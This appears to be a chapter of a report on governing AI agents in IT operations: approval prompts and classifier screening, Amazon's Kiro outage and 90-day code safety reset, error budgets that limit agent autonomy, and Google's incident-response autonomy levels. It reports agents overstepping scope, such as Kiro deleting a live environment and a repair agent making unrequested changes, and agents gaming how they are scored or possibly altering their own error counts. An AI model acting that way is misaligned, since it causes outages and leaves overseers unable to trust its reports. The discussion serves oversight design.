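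It isn't clear that people review actions more carefully when they have fewer to approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group was asked only about the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9%. Fewer prompts didn't lead people to block more of the seven, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

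A third group in the same experiment wrote standing rules in advance, as an organization does for standard changes. This group did worst, blocking about 40% of overreaching actions. Its members could choose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most of the decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits to this group without randomizing, so the size of the difference between this group and the others is less certain than its direction.

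Somebody also has to decide which actions count as dangerous. When Turan had a language model play different reviewers and label the 125 actions, the "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 safe and the "cautious" one 45. Sending the auditor file described by Hossain and colleagues is even harder to classify, because it looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

Another response is to ask users to approve plans instead of individual steps, as the coding agent Devin does, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans, since users may reject a safe plan because it is clumsy or solves the wrong problem.

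*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that plan approval also can't catch a mistake in the details of a command. An engineer might approve a plan to restart one payment server, and the agent might then restart all of them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that were exactly what the user had requested but had unrequested effects. A deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and a database migration also dropped three tables. As a remedy, the paper tests running the command in an isolated copy of the system first and showing its effects to the approver, a language model that takes a median of 3.2 seconds.

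The most widespread response is to have a second model screen requests. Claude Code calls this auto mode, and it is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without screening. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't affect its decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

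The classifier works in two stages. In Anthropic's original tests, a quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reconsidered the actions the first had flagged, which cut false blocks to 0.4%. However, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

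In the later experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The human testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both in sequence would have caught 943, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

The screening was much weaker on less obvious cases. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three products on operations tasks such as canceling jobs and restarting services. The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. These actions were ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, such as another user's files, whereas the planted commands had been plainly dangerous.

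In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, owner and component. On the same actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Switching to a stronger checking model gave no consistent improvement. However, the added sentences came from the test's answer key, and a real user may not know the limits well enough to write them down.

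Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its own experiment does little to support that advice, unless those reviewers have more information, more time and more to lose than the testers did.

### Slower cycles and the change record

Some people in IT service management think ITIL's controls come at the wrong moment for agents. *Agentic AI Doesn’t Wait. Can ITIL Still Lead?*, a post on the community site of the software company ServiceNow, argues that ITIL's control points were designed for slower cycles in which people pass work to one another. It argues that an agent may fix a fault before anyone has categorized it, so waiting for approval only prolongs the outage. The post recommends that people set limits in policy beforehand and let agents act within them. It lists lost revenue and longer exposure to security holes among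 the harms of waiting but gives no figures, and it recommends keeping the policies on ServiceNow's own platform.

The opposing view is that agents make ITIL's records more necessary. *Soei* (2026) found that about one in four of the episodes it studied in which an agent changed code ended without verification, even though a person was present at the end of every one. That person is no longer there once agents run for hours and deploy their own changes. The company then needs a record of which agent and model made each change, on whose instruction, and what independent evidence, gathered after the change, shows that it works. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) keeps the old structure for similar reasons, but turns the change request into a statement of intent and the approval into someone's acceptance of responsibility.

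The ServiceNow post also calls for a log of every action and the policy that permitted it, so the disagreement is over whether the agent should have to stop for approval before acting. A good log may be enough for a restart that anyone can repeat, but it can't restore a deleted table.

The log also has to be complete. Nispel imagines a repair agent that fixes a network overnight but also makes three other changes, broader than anyone intended. Nothing flags these changes to the person reading the logs in the morning. Hossain and colleagues' system guards against this by recording the commands and their effects directly instead of relying on the agent's own account.

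A record written before the work starts can help the agent and its checker as well as an investigator. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request naming the environment, the owner and the component, which is close to what an engineer already enters on an ITIL change ticket. A company that passed its tickets to the agent and the checker would give both much of the information they lacked in those tests.

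## Amazon's outages and its return to stricter review

Amazon tightened human review of changes to its production systems twice within a few months, first after an AI agent reportedly deleted part of a live system in December 2025, and again after its retail website failed several times in March 2026. Most of the details come from leaked documents and unnamed employees cited by the Financial Times, Business Insider and CNBC, and Amazon disputes important parts of them.

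### The Kiro incident

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells by subscription. In December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment," and a 13-hour outage followed, mainly affecting China. The Financial Times based this account on four people familiar with the matter, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention," The Stack reports.

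According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro had an operator's permissions, and AWS did not require a second person to review its actions. The agent therefore worked without separation of duties. Its permissions might have been narrower if AWS had given it its own identity.

Amazon replied in February 2026 that the event was "extremely limited." It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions the engineer was using), and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also said the Financial Times's report of a second AWS outage involving AI tools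 was "entirely false."

These accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. The newspaper's sources describe what the agent chose to do, and Amazon describes why it was able to do it. The agent's role determined how much damage a bad choice could cause, but not how likely the agent was to make one. As Amazon says, a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't mean a person would have been as likely to do it. Engineers often delete and rebuild test copies because nobody depends on them, but most would hesitate to do the same to a system with customers on it.

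Amazon's reply doesn't explain why Kiro's own safeguard failed. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. A role that is too broad lets the agent delete more, but Kiro should still have asked first. Perhaps the engineer had turned off its authorization requests, or perhaps Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, as most of Anthropic's testers did when they saw a dangerous command.

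Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Stack notes that Amazon did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who approves an agent's access at 9 a.m. also won't see its decision to delete something at 10 unless each destructive command is reviewed too.

Meanwhile, Amazon's managers were pressing employees to use Kiro. Engadget reports that they had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. Such a goal increases the number of changes agents make, whether or not the controls on those agents are ready.

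Ordinary automation can also cause much larger failures. In October 2025, two months before the Kiro incident, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and Amazon's own Alexa. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Business Insider obtained internal figures for two of the incidents, and NDTV repeats those figures.

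| | March 2 | March 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What customers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No checkout, prices or account information for about six hours |
| Reported loss | About 120,000 orders, with 1.6 million errors | 6.3 million orders |
| Cause in the internal documents | Amazon's AI tool Q, in part | A production change made outside the formal documentation and approval process |

Of the 6.42 million orders reported lost on those two days, 98% were lost on March 5, when someone bypassed an existing rule. The outage that the documents link to an AI tool accounts for the other 2%. The order counts for both days may overstate lost sales, because some shoppers probably came back later and bought the same things.

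Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon at the time blamed "a software code deployment" for an outage with the same symptoms as the one on March 5. More than 22,000 users reported that outage to the tracking site Downdetector.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's e-commerce systems, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting on March 10 to the failures. A note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. Both CNBC and the Financial Times saw that wording, according to Fortune (2026), and CNBC reported that the document no longer included it by the time of the meeting. According to CNBC, Treadwell also acknowledged in the note that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI.

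In a public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the underlying cause, unrelated to AI, was that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. It has since updated its internal guidance. It also said the incidents affected only its retail systems, not AWS.

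The deleted wording and Amazon's reply can both be accurate, because "AI-assisted" is broader than "AI-written." An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change even if the engineer wrote all the code. But one such incident is weak evidence of a trend. Amazon's reply covers only the recent outages, whereas Treadwell dated the trend to the third quarter of 2025.

In the wiki incident, a person decided to follow the tool's advice. Requiring human approval of an agent's actions would have added little, since a human was already making the change and had the wrong information.

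### The disputed sign-off rule

Amazon may never have adopted the best-known part of its reported response, a requirement that junior and mid-level engineers get a senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. The requirement comes from a Financial Times report, summarized in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Rogelberg notes that Amazon told Fortune it has no such requirement, and Amazon said in its public reply that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

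Later accounts often leave out the dispute. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the extra senior reviews as fact and recommends that other businesses require senior review on critical systems. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents whose summary is labeled AI-generated, blames inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the services affected. A company that copies the sign-off rule from Amazon may be wrong to think Amazon adopted it.

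### The 90-day code safety reset

The internal documents do describe new rules, but these cover critical systems in general. Treadwell announced "temporary safety practices which will introduce controlled friction," according to Business Insider's report, as quoted by NDTV. The rules were to last 90 days and apply to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers. These systems include ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

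This is consistent with Amazon's denial. The reset reportedly required two reviewers for any code change to these systems, whether made with or without AI. Amazon could therefore truthfully say that it had added no approval requirement specifically for engineers who use AI tools, although those engineers now needed more approvals to change a critical system.

The measures come from several traditions. The table includes the peer review that AWS added after the Kiro incident, which was a separate decision.

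| Measure | What it requires | Tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access (AWS) | A colleague's review before someone gets access to the live system | Database administration, which restricts access; ITIL's separation of duties |
| Two reviewers | Two people check each code change | ITIL's separation of duties, in a stricter form |
| Documentation and approval tool | Engineers record the change and get approval in one system | ITIL's change record and approval gate |
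| Executive audits | Senior managers examine how teams handle changes to critical systems | ITIL's governance and review |
| Automated checks | Software tests code against Amazon's central reliability rules | Continuous deployment for the method, SRE for the rules |

The audits appear in *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the other measures.

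Most of the reset consists of ITIL practices, applied only where a failure would do the most damage. That fits ITIL's current advice better than sending every change to a board would. Slowing down after a run of failures resembles SRE's error budget, but a team with an error budget agrees on the limit beforehand, whereas Treadwell judged after the outages that there had been too many.

Two reviewers should catch more unsafe requests than one would, provided they make different mistakes. The least-informed volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved 55% of unsafe requests. If two reviewers each did the same and erred independently, both would approve about 30%. But if they relied on the same outdated wiki, the second might catch nothing that the first had missed. Reviewers may also be less careful when they know a colleague will check, which would shrink the benefit further.

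The approval tool addresses the cause of the March 5 outage more directly, but only if engineers can't deploy without it. Amazon already had a formal process for documenting and approving changes, and someone deployed a change without using it. Telling engineers that the process is now mandatory still relies on them to follow it. Deployment software can enforce the process by rejecting any change without an approved record, but it needs an emergency route for repairs during an outage, and engineers may start using that route for other changes.

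None of the reported measures would shorten an outage or limit how many shoppers it affected. If the losses on March 5 were spread evenly over the six hours, Amazon lost about 1.05 million orders an hour. Reversing the change within an hour would have saved roughly 5.25 million orders, even if the review had been poor. Releasing the change to 5% of shoppers first, and reversing it after an hour, would have limited the loss to about 50,000 orders. Amazon may already have had tools to do both. If so, it would be useful to know why they didn't work that day.

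Treadwell presented the extra reviews as a stopgap and wrote that Amazon would also invest in "deterministic and agentic safeguards." Deterministic safeguards are fixed rules that give the same result every time, such as a check that blocks any change without an approved record. Agentic safeguards use AI to examine a change and may give different results for the same code.

### After the 90 days

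If the reset began with the March 10 meeting, it ended around June 8. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether it then extended, relaxed or automated the rules, or to have released later incident figures, and the information that has come out since is indirect.

Amazon was working on automated review while the reset was still running. On April 8, it advertised for an engineer to join the team that builds its code review tools (*Software Development Engineer II*, 2026). The projects included "AI-powered code review assistance" and autonomous agents for development work. This matches Treadwell's plan, but a company of Amazon's size would probably have been hiring for such work anyway.

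In late June, Amazon's top security engineer argued that having a person approve an AI system's actions doesn't work because people are "not terribly consistent," according to *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026), an article on a local news site. This argument agrees with the experiments on approval prompts but seems to conflict with Amazon's policy of adding a second human reviewer. The two could be compatible if Amazon regards two reviewers as the best it can do until its automated checks are ready.

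By October, Amazon's engineering leaders were also questioning how the company measured AI use. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to the company's software engineers, calls measures such as AI tool adoption and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and favors long-term outcomes. This contrasts with a goal of 80% weekly use. But the memo also tells engineers who haven't started using AI to do so as soon as possible, and the leaders expect the flawed measures to keep tracking useful output for some time. Amazon also still values speed. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an AWS team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

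Shoppers reported trouble with Amazon's website and app again on Black Friday, November 27. One tracker counted 1,452 reports in an hour, compared with the usual 62, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday?* (2026). Amazon had not given a cause or confirmed the scale that morning, and reports on such trackers could reflect either a broad failure or slow pages under heavy traffic. The count isn't comparable to the 22,000 reports in March because it comes from a different tracker and covers a single hour.

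Even a complete list of later outages would be weak evidence of whether the reset worked. Amazon introduced the rules after four severe incidents in one week, so the following weeks were likely to look better whatever it did. Ninety days is also a short time to judge rare events. If severe incidents happened independently and averaged one every two months, about 22% of 90-day periods would have none, even if the new rules had no effect. Because Amazon made several changes together, an improvement wouldn't show which measures had helped.

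The cause of the earlier trend is just as uncertain. Treadwell dated it to the quarter in which Amazon launched Kiro, but around that time Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January, as Roytburg reports. According to NDTV, engineers with AI tools were also producing more code, which strained the usual reviews. That alone could have raised the number of outages, even if AI-written code were as good as any other.

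Amazon could run a better test by comparing how the change failure rate moved over the same months in the two groups of systems, the about 335 that the reset covered and the rest, which apparently stayed under their old rules. The comparison would be imperfect, because the covered systems are critical ones that differ from the others and would have had extra attention after such public failures. It would also have to continue past the 90 days, in case engineers had held back their riskiest changes until the second reviewer was no longer required.

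## Error budgets as a limit on agent autonomy

An error budget sets the limit on failure in advance, unlike Amazon's reset. The people who build a service and the people who run it agree how much failure to allow, and they slow changes once the service reaches that limit. Several recent proposals would apply the same rule to AI agents. An agent would act alone while its failures stayed within the limit, and people would check more of its work as it got closer to the limit.

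### How Google's budget works

A service level objective (SLO) is a numerical reliability target, such as serving 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The error budget is one minus the SLO, here 0.1%, which allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage in 30 days. According to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book, Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) describes a game service that receives a million requests in four weeks. With a 99.9% SLO, it may fail 1,000 of them.

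Engineers also track the burn rate, which is how fast the service is spending its budget:

burn rate = observed error rate ÷ error rate the SLO allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. At 14.4, a 30-day budget lasts 50 hours, so a single hour uses 2% of it. A complete outage under a 99.9% target has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the whole budget in 43 minutes. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests these starting points for a 30-day budget:

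| Burn rate | Measured over | Budget spent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | Page the on-call engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | Page the on-call engineer |
| 1 | 3 days | 10% | Open a ticket for a working day |

Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks halts every change except top-priority repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its SLO. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and fix the root cause.

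This approach treats some failure as acceptable. Google considers 100% reliability the wrong target for almost everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether the service behind an app works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Each step in reliability can also cost 100 times as much as the last. In one of Google's examples, a service with $1 million in revenue would gain $900 by improving from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. A team that stays well within its error budget is probably testing too much or releasing too slowly.

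The budget also gives developers and operators a way to settle their old dispute over speed and safety, which Google observes may otherwise be decided by little more than who negotiates better. Product managers choose the SLO, a monitoring system counts the errors, and both sides can see how much of the budget is left. Developers close to the limit have their own reason to test more, because exceeding it would delay their next launch. But this works only if the operators have the authority to stop a launch, and Google concedes that developers may not accept a freeze unless management orders it.

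Changes pile up during a complete stop, as they do in any change freeze, and Google Cloud (2018) says it has seen a series of broken releases follow. Teams can respond in steps instead. In one scenario from Google Cloud, half of a service fails for an hour and nobody knows why. The developers and reliability engineers first spend a week investigating together, and they pause feature releases only if they still haven't found the cause.

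### From releases to autonomy

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the budget to the decisions agents make. CASE is a set of controls for companies that run many agents, and its error budget is

B = (1 − SLO) × N

where N is the number of decisions in the period. Errors include invented actions, actions outside the agent's scope, policy breaches and cost overruns, as well as ordinary failures. The framework then ties autonomy to the budget that remains:

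a(t) = g(budget remaining at time t), where g is non-decreasing

Here a(t) is how much the agents may do without a person at time t. "Non-decreasing" means that a smaller remaining budget never brings more autonomy. As the budget shrinks, people review more decisions, and when it runs out, the company stops expanding what agents may do. Telukunta and colleagues contrast this with autonomy "granted by approval memo," and they believe they are the first to propose it as a stated governance mechanism. Each company chooses the steps, since the formula does not specify them.

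Suppose a company's customer support agents make 20,000 decisions a month under a 99.5% SLO, which allows 100 errors. By day 10 they have made 60. An even pace would have been 33, so the burn rate is 1.8, and the budget will run out on day 17. The company might have agreed on these steps beforehand:

| Budget left | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | Act alone on anything reversible, with spot checks |
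| 10% to 50% | Act alone on routine requests, but get approval for refunds and account changes |
| Less than 10% | Propose actions for people to carry out |

With 40 errors left, the agents drop to the middle row. To make those 40 last for 20 days, the company has to cut errors from six a day to two. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the best approval screen approved 24% of unsafe requests. If this company's reviewers missed the same share and errors were spread evenly, they would have to check 88% of the agents' 667 daily decisions to reach that target. That would take about 5.4 hours a day, and they would wrongly block about 80 harmless decisions. They could check far fewer if most errors came from one kind of decision. CASE recommends tracking the budget by type of violation, which would help the company find out whether they do.

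The company also has to decide whether to count errors that reviewers catch. If it leaves them out, the agents will appear to improve as soon as people start checking their work. They will then regain their autonomy and make the same errors again. It makes more sense to base the decision to restore autonomy on everything the agents proposed, including what reviewers rejected.

Microsoft has released software that works in a similar way. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, explains that the software restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy and lifts the restriction when the agent recovers. For the support agents, that would allow 200 violations a month. A draft specification for the toolkit, Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), instead lets 0.5% of tasks fail by default but sets policy compliance at 100%, which leaves no budget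 for violations. When a budget runs out, the software can send an alert, freeze new deployments, slow the agent down or cut it off. By default it only sends an alert, so the budget doesn't limit an agent's autonomy unless the company changes the setting.

The draft's burn-rate formula also appears to contain an arithmetic mistake. It divides the budget by the number of seconds in the period, so an agent that uses its budget at exactly the allowed pace over 30 days would have a burn rate of 2,592,000 instead of 1. A company that used the formula as written would get a critical alert after almost any error.

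### Money, risk and human attention

An agent can stay within its error budget and still use up more of the reviewers' time than the company can spare. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes an "Agentic Autonomy Budget" that limits three things together: money, risk and human attention. For each task, the company would compare possible plans and choose the one with the highest score:

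score = expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention

The company sets the weights λ, μ and ν. It considers only plans that meet its security rules, policies and SLOs, however valuable the task is.

Suppose cleaning up some old records is worth $500, and the company measures everything in dollars with each weight set to 1. If the agent works alone, it costs $20 to run and has a 2% chance of making a mistake. If an engineer also spends half an hour on the task, the agent costs $25 to run, the engineer's time costs $50, and the chance of a mistake falls to 0.5%.

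| Cost of a mistake | Score if the agent works alone | Score with an engineer's review |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | −$120 | $275 |
| $2,000 | $440 | $415 |

The engineer should review the work when a mistake would cost $30,000 but not when it would cost $2,000. If reviewers have a backlog, the company can raise ν to reserve their time for the riskiest tasks. This is an advantage over a plain error budget, which requires more review whether or not anyone is available to do it.

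The weakness is that the choice depends on knowing how much review cuts the chance of a mistake, here from 2% to 0.5%, and few companies will have measured this for their own agents and reviewers. Bhati presents the scheme as a proposal that still needs validation.

### The missing results

No organization appears to have published results from limiting agents' autonomy with an error budget. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run every mechanism in CASE at very large companies, but they report no error rates or incident counts from before or after. They reserve budget-controlled autonomy for the top of their maturity scale, and all 35 public deployments they scored fell in the lowest band. Microsoft's post gives no outcome data either. Google, which invented error budgets, uses them more narrowly with agents, including a service's budget status in its risk checks.

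In *AI Agents Are Everywhere. Their Operational Reliability Isn't*, an undated post for a company that sells SLO software, Kurson adds that no AI lab publishes a numerical SLO for its agents or commits to an error budget. Customers therefore have to set their own targets. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists some of what such a commitment would have to specify, including how much uncertainty is tolerable and how to measure the coverage of checks, and treats these as open research problems.

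Without results, the case for the method rests on how well its assumptions carry over from web requests to agents' decisions.

### A deleted database and a wrong label

CASE's formula counts every error equally. If one of the support agents deletes a production database, it has made one bad decision out of 20,000, and the company still has 99 errors left in its budget. Kiro's decision to delete a live environment at AWS would have counted the same as putting the wrong label on a ticket.

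Google's original budget has less of this problem because it counts failed requests, which are a rough measure of harm. A release that breaks a service for all users for an hour uses 139% of a 30-day budget at 99.9%, while one that breaks it for 1% of users uses 1.4%. But Google recognizes that the same number of failures can do very different amounts of damage. It compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. In the second case, Google would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down, regardless of how much budget remained.

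One remedy is to weight errors by severity. The company might count a wrong label as 1 point, a refund to the wrong customer as 10 and the deletion of a table that it can restore from a backup as 50. It could also deduct any outage an agent causes from the affected service's own error budget, so that the deduction reflects how many customers the outage reached and how long it lasted.

Weights don't help with acts that nobody can undo. An error budget restricts an agent only after it has failed, which is too late if, for example, it has permanently deleted data. It is better to allow no budget for these acts and either block them or require approval every time. CASE includes approval gates for high-consequence actions alongside its budget, and Microsoft's 100% target for policy compliance similarly leaves no budget for violations. But a 100% target doesn't prevent the first violation. Only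 a block or an effective approval process can do that, and the experiments on approval prompts give reason to doubt that approvals are effective. An error budget is therefore most useful for frequent mistakes that the company can repair.

### Rare errors

Budgets also work poorly when there is little to count. As noted earlier, 3,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. To show that its agents make an irreversible mistake less than once in 100,000 decisions, the support company would need about 300,000 decisions without such a mistake. At its current volume that would take 15 months, and the supplier might well replace the underlying model before then.

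The error budget is also volatile when volume is low. In one of Google's examples, a service gets ten requests an hour under a 99.9% SLO. A single failure raises that hour's error rate to 10%, a burn rate of 100, and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. Agents often work at this scale. An agent that makes 400 decisions a month under a 99.5% target is allowed two errors. Even if its true error rate is exactly on target, it has about a 14% chance of using up both in the first ten days and losing its autonomy through bad luck.

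Even 20,000 decisions a month are too few for Google's fastest alert to be reliable. Two errors in an hour would trigger it, and if the agents worked around the clock and made errors at exactly the target rate, that would happen by chance about six times a month. The company would do better to measure errors over days.

Google suggests several remedies for services that receive few requests, and most have an equivalent for agents. A company can generate artificial requests, which for an agent might mean practice tasks with known answers in a test copy of the system. Google cautions that artificial requests may succeed while real ones fail, which would hide the problem. A company can also pool several services under one budget, but it may then miss the complete failure of one of them.

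Adding decisions can also inflate the budget. Because B grows with N, an agent that splits one task into ten small decisions gets ten times the error allowance for the same work. Counting finished tasks instead would remove that loophole but leave fewer events to measure.

A good record also has to predict future behavior. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026) argue in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* that it doesn't for agents that keep learning after release. Their hypothetical refund agent handles thousands of complaints and gradually becomes more generous than company policy allows. An error budget handles slow drift better than a one-time approval does, because the company keeps counting violations and reduces the agent's autonomy as they rise. It handles sudden change, such as a new model, less well, because most of the past month's record then comes from the old model. A company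 could require each new model to earn its autonomy again. Microsoft's toolkit similarly starts new agents with read-only access, and it lowers an agent's trust score over time if nothing confirms its good behavior.

### Errors that come together

In the support company's example, 60 errors by day 10 would be strong evidence that the agents have become less reliable if errors were independent. Agents whose true error rate was on target would then have that many only about one time in 50,000. But errors may arrive in bursts, for example when every agent misreads the same new refund rule. If they come 20 at a time, 60 errors are only three bursts, and agents that are on target in the long run would have that many by day 10 about 23% of the time, so the same count would be much weaker evidence.

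Errors are likely to come in bursts when a company runs many copies of one model, because the copies tend to share blind spots. Telukunta and colleagues also warn that errors can spread. In a scenario they constructed from separate real failures, one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records the supposed theft in a memory it shares with other agents. The others act on that record and start locking accounts and isolating devices.

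How far errors spread depends on k, the average number of further errors that each error causes. If k stays constant and below 1, one original error leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) errors in total, including itself, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If k stays at 1 or above, the expected total has no limit unless something stops the spread. A company could therefore have a low error rate for months and then use up its whole error budget in an afternoon.

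CASE's remedies include using different models for critical work and dividing agents into groups that can't pass errors to one another. Bhati cautions that a second model may make the same mistakes as the first, and that using several models costs more. The error budget can help a little if the company restricts every agent running on the same model when one begins to fail, instead of waiting for each to use up its own allowance.

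### Errors that nobody counts

When a web request fails, the server usually returns an error code that monitoring software can count, but an agent's wrong decision may look like a success. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents this in a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents that had stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks passed throughout most of them.

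In one incident, a badly encoded character caused a request to fail, and the software saved the error messages as research notes. A language model then summarized the notes in a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models.) The user received the analysis as an ordinary daily report, and an error budget based on the system's own checks would have counted it as a success.

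A person reading the output found roughly 70% of the failures. That share doesn't apply to agent errors in general, because Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed. The study also covers only one system, and its operators, Wu and an AI assistant, classified the incidents. Still, it shows that failures can get past automatic checks and last longer than a 30-day budget period.

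Hidden errors are particularly harmful when the budget controls autonomy. If the company doesn't notice an agent's mistakes, the budget stays full and the agent keeps its autonomy or gains more. Of two equally unreliable agents, the one with worse monitoring will be allowed to do more.

People could check a random sample. Checking 1,000 of the month's 20,000 decisions at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. If they found five errors, exactly the target rate, the true total for the month could still be anywhere from about 33 to 233 (95% confidence interval), so the company couldn't tell whether it had used a third of its error budget or more than twice the budget.

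A second language model could check every decision, but it would have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the correct decisions, it would count 199 false errors against a budget of 100. Microsoft's draft relies on a model to judge how often an agent invents facts, so that model's accuracy matters as much as the target.

A more promising method is to plant known errors and see how many the checks find. If they find 30 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 60%, so if 60 real errors have been recorded, the true total is probably near 100. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Wu similarly breaks things on purpose to test the system's checks, and one such test revealed that 67 of them had been running empty code for months. Wu also spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, and this continued to find more problems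 than the automatic checks did.

All of these remedies assume that errors are accidents, which may not be true of agents. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that agents in a security test had tried to learn how they were being scored. Bhati cites another test, on long programming tasks, in which agents gamed the scoring in 13.8% of attempts. An agent that can influence its error count could keep its budget full without making fewer mistakes. At Google, the monitoring system gives developers and operators a neutral measurement. To keep the measurement neutral for agents, a company would need to set permissions so that they can't read or alter the system that counts their errors.

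## Google's agents for incident response, and how such agents perform

Google keeps the agent that plans a response separate from the software that carries it out. When a service fails, an agent called AI Operator investigates and proposes an action to mitigate the incident, which means stopping the harm to users even if the underlying fault isn't fixed yet. AI Operator can't change production directly, so it sends a request to a safety service, which either carries out the action or asks an engineer to approve it. The white paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues describes the agent, the safety service and the autonomy levels that determine when AI Operator may act alone.

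### Five levels of autonomy

| Level | What the software does | What people do | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Raises alerts | Investigate, decide and act | |
| L1 | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Decide and act | Tools that can investigate |
| L2 | Also carries out the action once someone approves it | Approve each action | Reliable proposals and a safe way to carry them out |
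| L3 | Decides and acts alone in specific, well-defined situations | Handle new or complicated incidents | High measured precision and strong safety controls |
| L4 | Plans a series of actions and adjusts it until the service is stable | Set the limits | The ability to manage a complex incident from start to finish |

One agent can work at several levels. AI Operator acts alone (L3) in minor incidents but needs approval (L2) for critical operations.

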